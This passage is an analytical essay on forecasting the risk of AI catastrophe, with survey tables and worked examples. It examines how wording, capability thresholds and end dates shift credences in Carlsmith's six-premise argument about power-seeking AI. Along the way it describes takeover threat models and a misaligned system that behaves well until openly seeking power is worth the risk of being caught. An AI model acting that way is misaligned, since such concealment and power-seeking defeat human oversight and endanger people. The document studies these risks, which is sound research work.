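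Bar-Hillel found the opposite error for events that can happen in several ways. The chance of getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10 percent red marbles is 52 percent, but people preferred to bet on the single draw with a 50 percent chance. High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment are both claims that "some" systems or some of their power-seeking will have a certain result, so they may resemble these seven draws. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 percent. A reader who pictured a single company might guess much lower. This bias would make the product too low, so Bar-Hillel's results don't show whether people would overestimate or underestimate it for premises that combine both kinds of event.

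Vivid details can mislead people even when they aren't multiplying probabilities. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension. A detailed story of an AI takeover could likewise make a takeover seem more probable, even to someone who estimates its overall probability without dividing it into premises.

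### Does splitting make estimates more accurate?

Most research on this question concerns quantities rather than the probabilities of single events. To estimate how much of a product a country buys in a year, for example, a person can split the problem and multiply the population by the share of people who use the product and the amount each user buys. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten such problems to 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other problems, it often made the estimates worse.

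Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is only weakly comparable to guessing a national total, although the risk is uncertain and, if very small, might also count as extreme. People may misjudge a national total by a factor of a hundred, while their guesses for its parts are usually closer and some of the errors cancel out. Probabilities can't go above 100 percent, so a person who should give a premise 98 percent has almost no room to err upward. Six such premises can easily produce a combined probability that is too low, because no large overestimate can offset the underestimates.

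In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) studied a more closely related problem, people's probability distributions for uncertain quantities. Splitting the quantities into parts improved neither the accuracy of the estimates nor how well people judged their own uncertainty. Researchers could check the answers in these studies against known values, but they can't do that for the six premises, so they can't tell whether Carlsmith's 5 percent is more accurate than a direct estimate would have been.

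### Differently worded questions about AI risk

*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. To test different wordings, the group assigned each participant one of three questions about the worst outcomes. All three referred to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

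| What the question described | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing the outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the second question should be no higher than answers to the first. But their median and mean were both higher. In the 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, the median was also higher for the second question, at 10 percent compared with 5 percent for the first. This looks like the forecasters' mistake about Poland, since naming a cause may have helped people imagine the result.

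The evidence is weaker than the doubled median suggests. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent, so a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The last column, from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows a gap of only four percentage points, which chance alone could easily produce in groups of this size. Grace and colleagues also describe the answers as mostly consistent across the three wordings.

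If the effect is real, it matters for Carlsmith's argument, which is about loss of control. People who read six premises describing how humans could lose control of AI might give a higher total probability than people who only consider "AI advances". Support theory predicts a lower total, because the premises also draw attention to ways of avoiding catastrophe. Neither the survey nor the laboratory studies tested the two effects against each other.

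Participants also divided 100 percent among five options for how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity. The worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a mean of 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the 9 percent to be the higher figure, because people answering the five-option question were told to assume that the technology would exist, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction. Fox and Clemen's theory could explain the lower figure, since it holds that people start from 20 percent for each of five options but from 50 percent for a single event. Both medians were 5 percent, so the difference in means comes from people who gave high answers.

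The largest wording effect in the survey involved dates. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor requires machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time, or full automation should come first. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. A premise like Timelines, with a deadline of 2070, would therefore be more likely than not if it referred to tasks but less likely than not if it referred to occupations. The biases described above would have to be extraordinarily strong to move a single credence that far.

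AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the gap between the two dates narrowed to 56 years, with forecasts of 2042 and 2098. The survey's authors don't know exactly why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. About 10 percent of the invited researchers took part, and the authors believe employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented.

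The median answer to the question about AI advances rose from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, since a modest increase could have pushed it from one round number to the next. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2 percent for all three wordings combined, but a combined figure can hide large differences. In 2023, the question about control and the question about the next 100 years had a combined mean of 16.9 percent, close to the figure for the general question, although their separate means were five points apart.

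Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question. Their median estimate matched the one from the latest survey of researchers. The match isn't independent evidence about the risk, since the models' training data may include earlier surveys and the arguments behind them. But models could be useful for testing definitions, because an experimenter can give one model the six-premise and three-premise versions in separate sessions, so that the first answer can't influence the second. Carlsmith couldn't test himself this way because he would remember his first answer. People might respond differently from models to the change in wording, though.

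Errors can also arise when researchers report people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. In one question, the institute asked participants to predict how panelists would later describe the pace of AI progress, but it reported the answers as probabilities of different scenarios. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected only 60 percent of panelists to call it slow, would have appeared to give slow progress a 60 percent chance. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the mistake.

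### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect, a 750,000-fold difference, comes from a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran on members of the public alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

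The institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the tournament, disagreed about the cause. One thought the examples would have the larger effect, because people would choose numbers close to the ones they had just read. Another expected the gap to remain even with very few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and other rare events, and percentages used for things like elections, where the probability is typically between 5 and 95 percent. Testing all four combinations of format and examples would separate the two explanations.

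One commenter also asked whether superforecasters and experts would show the same effect. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median of 0.38 percent, so they were willing to use very small percentages, though they might still have given lower numbers in the other format. AI experts gave 3 percent, which is closer to the public's 5 percent for extinction from any cause, so the format could have affected their answers more.

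The format should matter less for Carlsmith's premises than for his total. His lowest credence in a premise is 40 percent, which few people would express as 1 in 2.5. A direct estimate of the total is more sensitive to the format, because a person who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has to choose among numbers that differ by factors of a thousand or more. Splitting the argument into premises reduces this problem as long as the credences are moderate. It helps less when forecasters give one premise a tiny probability, like the superforecasters who put High-Impact Failures below 0.1 percent. Their total depends mainly on how small a number they are willing to write for that premise.

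## Forecasts under different capability thresholds

Forecasts of "APS systems", "AGI" and "high-level machine intelligence" are about different events, and people expect some of them decades before others. Changing the threshold therefore changes the event being forecast, unlike restating a percentage as a "1 in X" chance. The choice of threshold directly affects the probability assigned to the Timelines premise and, through it, the five later premises.

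### Where the three lines fall

Carlsmith says an APS system must outperform the best humans at "some set" of powerful tasks, but doesn't say how many. The system should automate those tasks more or less fully, though it can consist of many smaller systems working together. An AI that beat every human hacker but had no other outstanding skill might qualify. A reader who pictures all of Carlsmith's examples, which include scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion, will imagine a far more powerful system.

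Carlsmith had not heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists. His own low bar is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one. Among more precise thresholds, he favors the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think AI has to reach that point to pose the threat he describes.

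The threshold for agentic planning is much lower. MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan moves, counts as a planner, as do various self-driving cars, but thermostats don't. Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies. It carries out complex strategies over long periods, but he wasn't sure that it represents the long-term consequences of its actions. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it doesn't use the plan to choose actions that promote an objective of its own. But a system can qualify even if it only answers questions, or plans only while it has a task.

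Requiring strategic awareness rules out most of these planners. Carlsmith thinks the world models of self-driving cars and AlphaGo are too narrow to qualify. He says strategic awareness comes in degrees, but as a rough benchmark, a system should be able to answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as humans can, and should use the same knowledge when it plans. In 2021, he thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

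### How a lower bar affects the total

A lower capability threshold also counts futures in which only weaker systems become feasible. This makes the Timelines premise more probable, but the systems it covers are less dangerous on average, so the later premises should become less probable.

Suppose a forecaster thinks highly capable systems have a 40 percent chance of becoming feasible by 2070, and systems that pass a lower bar have an 80 percent chance. For the highly capable systems, the forecaster accepts Carlsmith's credences in the other five premises, which multiply to 7.9 percent. The table shows how switching to the lower bar affects the forecast.

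| Threshold and assumption | Timelines | Other five premises together | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High bar | 40% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Low bar, if weaker systems can't cause a catastrophe | 80% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Low bar, if weaker systems are a quarter as dangerous | 80% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Low bar, with the later credences left alone | 80% | 7.9% | 6.3% |

In the third row, the total rises, as it should, because the lower threshold covers some catastrophes that the higher one leaves out. In the last row, the total doubles because the forecaster has mistakenly treated futures that contain only weak systems as equally dangerous to futures with strong ones.

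The Alignment Difficulty premise makes the correction harder than the table suggests, because it compares aligned APS systems with misaligned ones without specifying which APS systems to compare. The weakest ones might be easy to align and the strongest extremely hard. One reader could then call the premise false because an aligned APS system is easy to build, while another, thinking of the strongest systems, could call it true. The first reader's forecast would leave out every catastrophe that the strongest systems might cause.

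The superforecasters' answers offer a rough test of whether people make the correction. If they had agreed about the risk and differed only in the capability threshold they had in mind, those who gave Timelines a higher probability would have given the other five premises a lower joint probability. Among the 20 of 21 who gave exact figures for all six premises, the rank correlation between Timelines and the product of the other five is −0.06, or practically zero. We can't tell from these figures whether the superforecasters disagreed mainly about the world or whether some set a low threshold without adjusting their other probabilities.

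### Forecasts of different thresholds

The superforecaster panel's final figure of 80 percent for APS systems by 2070 was twice its 40 percent for AGI. The AGI questions came from a project started by the Future Fund, a grantmaking foundation. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* describes AGI as a world where a computer program can do any job that any human can do, including running entire companies, for $25 an hour or less. If the panel used the same definition, which seems likely, its threshold for AGI was far more demanding than the "some set" of tasks required for APS systems.

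The capability bar may not explain the whole gap, though. Timelines is only about whether people could build the systems at a reasonable cost, while the AGI question is about whether AGI will exist. If governments banned a technology that companies could afford to build, Timelines would still be true. The definition of strategic awareness probably matters less, since the one forecaster who answered under two definitions gave Timelines at least 83 percent under both.

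Forecasts by superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament varied even more with the definition. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave "advanced AI" a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13 percent chance by 2070, even with ten more years. AGI here meant AI that could fully substitute for human labor or that caused a comparably profound transformation. The second option should have made this definition easier to meet than the Future Fund's similar one, yet 13 percent is about a third of the 40 percent that the other panel of superforecasters gave for the same date.

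More recent forecasts cover a wide range of thresholds. The public forecasting platform Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes two of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that can automate all white-collar work. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's November 2026 update. Lee (2026) gives the median year from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

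| Forecasters | Threshold | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, autumn 2026 | First weakly general AI | Median of September 2027 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2026 | First general AI | Median of November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
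| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |

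None of these forecasts is about APS systems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Metaculus's general AI question, requires a single unified system that has general robotic abilities and can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio. A collection of separate programs for hacking and research could be an APS system without meeting these conditions. Conversely, a robot could assemble furniture and pass for human in conversation without outperforming the best people at anything that brings power. So it isn't clear whether APS systems should arrive before or after November 2030.

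The Metaculus medians are also hard to reconcile. On a third question, forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, superintelligent AI would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from separate questions can't be added exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for the one on general AI. The order might also be right, if a system can be superintelligent without being able to control a robot.

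The AI Impacts questions are the closest match to the threshold that Carlsmith favors, since the one about tasks uses nearly the same words. He cites an earlier version of the survey, published in 2017, in which researchers put the probability of machines that can do every task by 2066 at more than 30 percent or more than 50 percent, depending on how the question was framed. For full automation of labor, the figures were 3 and 10 percent. In that survey, whether the question was about tasks or labor as a whole affected the forecasts more than the framing did.

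But definitions can't explain all the disagreement in the table. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both describe AI that outperforms leading professionals at almost any office job. The project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts give a median of 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. The forecasters also had different information. The institute surveyed its experts months before the new evidence on AI research that led the project to shorten its forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, although the definition stayed the same.

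Recent experience favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. Accuracy over 18 months doesn't guarantee accuracy over decades, but these results suggest reading the later medians with some caution.

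The institute's superforecasters also gave earlier dates than Good Judgment's panel did. They gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and their forecasts imply roughly half that, 40 percent, by 2047. Good Judgment's panel had given 40 percent by 2070. The two groups were made up of different people and probably used different definitions, so we can't tell how much of the 23-year gap reflects a change of mind.

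Some forecasts specify no capability threshold. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and asks how anyone will score the prediction a year later.

### Whether the systems of 2026 qualify

Scientific research is the first item on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, and the most detailed public evidence concerns research on AI itself. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration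 to AI.

AI can speed up research without outperforming the best researchers. METR found that people still controlled the work and that most of the benefit came from using AI as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that, by METR's conclusions, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. If so, Anthropic's systems don't yet automate AI research as a whole, although they might outperform people at narrower tasks within it.

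In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. This figure estimates how much AI helps the person using it, while Carlsmith's definition compares the AI with the best humans. A tool could make an employee 12 times faster at routine work without coming close to an expert's judgment about which experiments to run.

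The acceleration estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they weighed it.

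Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply to such results. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' report and the policy and thought Anthropic's systems had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish wrote that in the following weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

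Forecasting is a better candidate for a task at which AI already beats the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September. But *AI forecasting in 2026* found that professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems in May, and warned that many claims to the contrary relied on questions whose answers were already known. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten also thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which forecasters must answer for five of Carlsmith's six premises.

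Forecasting can bring power in the form of money. Theo Summer, who co-founded a forecasting company, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on a prediction market, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But Summer chose the goal and used the tools. A program that only outputs probabilities, like the language model that writes a business plan, isn't an agentic planner until it uses its output to pursue an objective.

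For hacking, the uncertainty is more about whether AI agents outperform the best humans than about whether they plan. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that AI agents carried out. An agent that breaks into a computer system in several steps is plausibly planning, even if only during an assigned task. However, a successful break-in doesn't show that the agent is better than the best human hackers, since they also break into systems.

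Strategic awareness is the hardest part to check. Modern chatbots can explain what they could do with more computing power or what would happen if someone switched them off. Carlsmith's definition also requires a system to use this knowledge in its plans, but he warned that a language model's output may not directly reveal whether it is planning.

On a loose reading, a system qualifies if it beats the best humans at one powerful task, plans while doing its assignments and roughly understands what power would let it do. It seems plausible that some 2026 systems meet this standard, or that developers could build one that does. The Timelines premise only requires that building such a system is feasible, so unreleased models count too. On a strict reading, a system must fully automate whole fields, such as scientific research and military strategy, and outperform the best humans in them. The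 evidence from Anthropic suggests that current systems don't meet that standard even for AI research.

### What each reading does to a forecast made today

On the loose reading, the Timelines premise has a probability at or near 100 percent. The Incentives premise is almost as likely, since companies are already spending heavily on such systems. If both are set to 100 percent, only the last four premises affect the total. Carlsmith's credences in those four multiply to 9.9 percent, nearly double his original total.

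A forecaster should accept that figure only if the last four credences still fit the weaker systems now included. Suppose only systems on the strict reading can cause a catastrophe, and the forecaster still accepts Carlsmith's estimates of a 65 percent chance that these systems will be feasible by 2070 and an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build them. The total should then stay at 5.1 percent, so the product of the last four credences has to fall from 9.9 to 5.1 percent. Doubt about whether stronger systems will arrive now lowers these later credences instead of the first two.

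On the strict reading, the later credences can stay the same, but the credence for Timelines still has to be chosen. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters imply a 40 to 80 percent chance that its AGI threshold, which is similar to the strict reading, will be met by 2070. Multiplying that range by Carlsmith's other credences gives a total between 3.2 and 6.3 percent. Someone who finds the AI Futures Project more convincing might put Timelines near 100 percent, which would give a total of about 7.9 percent.

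If the other credences stay fixed, being certain that strict APS systems will become feasible raises Carlsmith's total only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Lowering Disempowerment from his 40 percent to the superforecasters' 5 percent would divide the total by eight. The choice of threshold can affect the total more through the later premises than through Timelines, because a forecaster who pictures a very good hacking program will give people a much higher chance of regaining control than one who pictures a system that outperforms humans at everything.

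## Forecasts under different end dates

Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 applies to all six premises, not only to Timelines. If companies could first afford to build APS systems in 2065, the release of misaligned systems, a trillion dollars of damage and the permanent disempowerment of humanity would all have to follow within five years for the premises to be true. If these steps took fifteen years, at least one premise would be false even though the catastrophe happened. The credences therefore depend on both whether and how quickly a person expects each step to follow the last.

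### Which premises depend on the date

High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment are the most sensitive to the deadline, because damage and loss of control take time to build up. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals may behave well long after its release, until openly seeking power is worth the risk of getting caught. Suppose such a system goes into use in 2065 and openly seeks power in 2080. It was practically PS-misaligned all along, because it eventually received an input on which it sought power. But if nothing else had gone wrong, High-Impact Failures would be false with a 2070 deadline and could be true with a 2090 one.

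The deadline matters less to someone who expects events to move fast. Carlsmith, for example, described to Garfinkel a takeover that would happen over perhaps less than five years.

A later deadline could lower the credence in Alignment Difficulty, because it adds futures in which APS systems arrive after more research, when alignment may be easier. Carlsmith notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. The overall probability of catastrophe can't fall, though, since any catastrophe that happens by 2070 also counts under a 2090 deadline.

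The invented example below groups possible futures by when APS systems become feasible. It assumes that anything that goes wrong does so within 20 years of that date, and it keeps Carlsmith's figures for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and Catastrophe.

| When APS systems become feasible | Probability | High-Impact Failures by 2070 | Disempowerment by 2070 | High-Impact Failures by 2090 | Disempowerment by 2090 |
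| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2050 | 40% | 77.5% | 48% | 77.5% | 48% |
| 2050 to 2070 | 25% | 45% | 18% | 77.5% | 48% |
| 2070 to 2090 | 15% | – | – | 45% | 18% |
| Any time before the deadline | 65% by 2070, 80% by 2090 | 65% | 40% | 71% | 44% |

With the 2070 deadline, the bottom row matches Carlsmith's credences and the total is 5.1 percent. With the 2090 deadline, three premises rise and the total is 7.7 percent. A forecaster who raised only Timelines, from 65 to 80 percent, would get only 6.3 percent, because they would be ignoring the extra time that systems arriving in the 2060s have to do harm. If Alignment Difficulty were only 20 percent for systems that arrive after 2070, the overall credence in that premise would fall to about 36 percent, but the total would still rise from 5.1 to 7.5 percent.

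### Carlsmith's revision to more than 10 percent

Raising Carlsmith's credence in Timelines from 65 to 100 percent would bring his total only to 7.9 percent, so his revision to more than 10 percent requires a higher credence in at least one other premise. The product of the other five credences would have to rise by more than a quarter if Timelines were at 100 percent, and nearly double if it stayed at 65 percent.

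Carlsmith could have made part of this change without deciding that AI systems are more dangerous. In the example, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 11.3 percent if APS systems arrive before 2050 and 2.5 percent if they arrive between 2050 and 2070. Someone who became certain of the earlier arrival would raise their total from 5.1 to 11.3 percent just because more years remain before the deadline. Carlsmith's note gives a new total but no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell how much of his revision comes from expecting the systems sooner.

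### The same forecasters at three dates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people to forecast the same outcomes by several end dates. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the median forecasts from 2022. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

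| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but the ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. The difference between the medians grows, from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

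The superforecasters also placed more of the risk late in the century, with about 92 percent of their extinction risk by 2100 coming after 2050, compared with 63 percent of the experts'. If the risk builds up evenly between 2050 and 2100, moving the deadline from 2100 to Carlsmith's 2070 would cut the superforecasters' median by more than half, to about 0.17 percent, and the experts' by less than 40 percent, to about 1.9 percent, although neither group would have changed its mind. These figures cover only extinction, so they aren't estimates of his total.

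### Forecasts to 2200 that assume AGI

After the tournament, a survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median probability of 0.225 percent to AI-caused extinction by 2100. Assuming AGI, they gave 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts had earlier given 2 percent by 2100, and with the same assumption they gave 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. Adding a century tripled the superforecasters' figure but raised the experts' by a sixth, which again suggests that superforecasters expected the danger to develop more slowly.

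The increase from 0.225 to 1 percent is harder to interpret, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without mentioning AI as the cause. The tournament's superforecasters had already given a median probability of 1 percent to extinction from all causes by 2100, without assuming AGI. Some of them may have answered the follow-up literally and included nuclear war and pandemics.

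Good Judgment's separate panel of superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. The same panel gave Carlsmith's argument a 1 percent chance. More than half of this five-point gap comes from the assumption, because the panel gave AGI by 2070 only a 40 percent chance, which reduces the 6 percent to 2.4 percent. The remaining difference could come from the extra 130 years or from the broader question, which doesn't require all six premises to be true.

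### Skeptics and concerned participants over a thousand years

The forecasts with the latest end date come from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI, which ran in April and May 2023. Over those two months, the skeptics' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. The groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years, with the skeptics at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

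The thousand-year question covered different outcomes as well as a longer period. For 2100, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The thousand-year question also counted AI halving the human population or lowering human well-being below 4 out of 10. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports enough intermediate forecasts to separate the effects of the two changes.

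| Outcome | Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Broader set of bad outcomes | Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Broader set of bad outcomes | 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Broader set of bad outcomes | 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Broader set of bad outcomes | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Broadening the outcome while keeping the date at 2100 reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 167 to 4.6, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the broader outcome accounts for about three-quarters of this narrowing and the longer period for the rest. In percentage points, however, the broader outcome widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period reduces it to 10. There is no forecast for existential catastrophe alone over a thousand years, so it isn't clear whether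 the groups would nearly agree on that too.

The end date still strongly affects forecasts of the broader outcomes. The concerned group expected nearly all of the risk before 2100, while the skeptics expected most of it later. Yet both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. The skeptics' doubts were about what would happen after such systems arrived, because they expected some important tasks to still require people, robotics to lag, and companies to be slow to adopt new technology.

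Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI's power over people to match or exceed the power that people had over other species in 2023. This outcome resembles Disempowerment, although some participants didn't consider it bad. The medians were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". A typical concerned participant would therefore call the outcome likely by 2070, while a typical skeptic would call it unlikely. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd to 24th centuries, because AI would need time to become capable enough, more time to become misaligned, and a long time after that to kill everyone.

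### What has to happen by the date

A deadline is also ambiguous if the wording doesn't specify which part of a catastrophe must happen before it. In the collaboration, a collapse only had to begin before 2100. One skeptic at first overlooked this, then realized that a collapse this century leading to near-certain extinction in 2120 or 2220 would count. This was one of three reasons the skeptic gave for raising their forecast from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. They then lowered it to 0.2 percent after working out that the question's economic threshold implied the deaths of at least 85 percent of people. Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise similarly leaves readers to decide whether people are already disempowered if a takeover is still under way in 2070 but they can no longer stop it.

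Distant end dates may also affect how people answer. Another skeptic had given existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.2 percent, but their answers to Carlsmith's series of questions implied a probability about a hundred times lower. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because the date was too far away for them to have any idea what would happen and partly because they disliked forecasting 0 percent. They then halved their direct forecast. The two sets of questions also differed in wording and end date, so the hundredfold gap doesn't measure the effect of hedging alone.

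### A fixed date or a condition

Carlsmith chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether his claims come true. A fixed date also makes it possible to check the forecast eventually, since a forecast with no deadline could always come true later.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 the organizers of the persuasion tournament scored people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088 percent, and the best-scoring fifth of experts gave 0.24 percent, both far below their groups' medians. As Hadshar acknowledges, nobody has established that people who predict others' answers well also forecast accurately over such long periods. Superforecasters may simply know one another's views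 well.

Earlier end dates allow forecasts to be tested, at least those about AI progress. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary summary, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had greatly underestimated short-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. Those results are a reason to doubt the superforecasters' expectations about timing, but they don't test how dangerous the systems will be once they exist.

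A forecast conditional on the arrival of advanced AI separates those two questions. Suppose one person is certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 and thinks they have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Another thinks the systems have a 25 percent chance of arriving by then, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. Both put the overall probability of catastrophe at 5 percent, although the second person considers the technology four times as dangerous. If the systems arrived tomorrow, the first person's forecast would stay at about 5 percent, while the second's would rise to about 20 percent.

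Conditional forecasts are also easier to update. In the follow-up survey, the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13 percent chance. If their 1 percent for extinction by 2100 given AGI by 2070 refers to extinction caused by AI, futures with AGI by 2070 contribute 0.13 percentage points of their 0.225 percent total. Someone who accepted those figures but gave AGI by 2070 an 80 percent chance would get a total of about 0.8 percent. That is probably too low, because someone that much more confident presumably also expects AGI to arrive earlier, which leaves more years before 2100.

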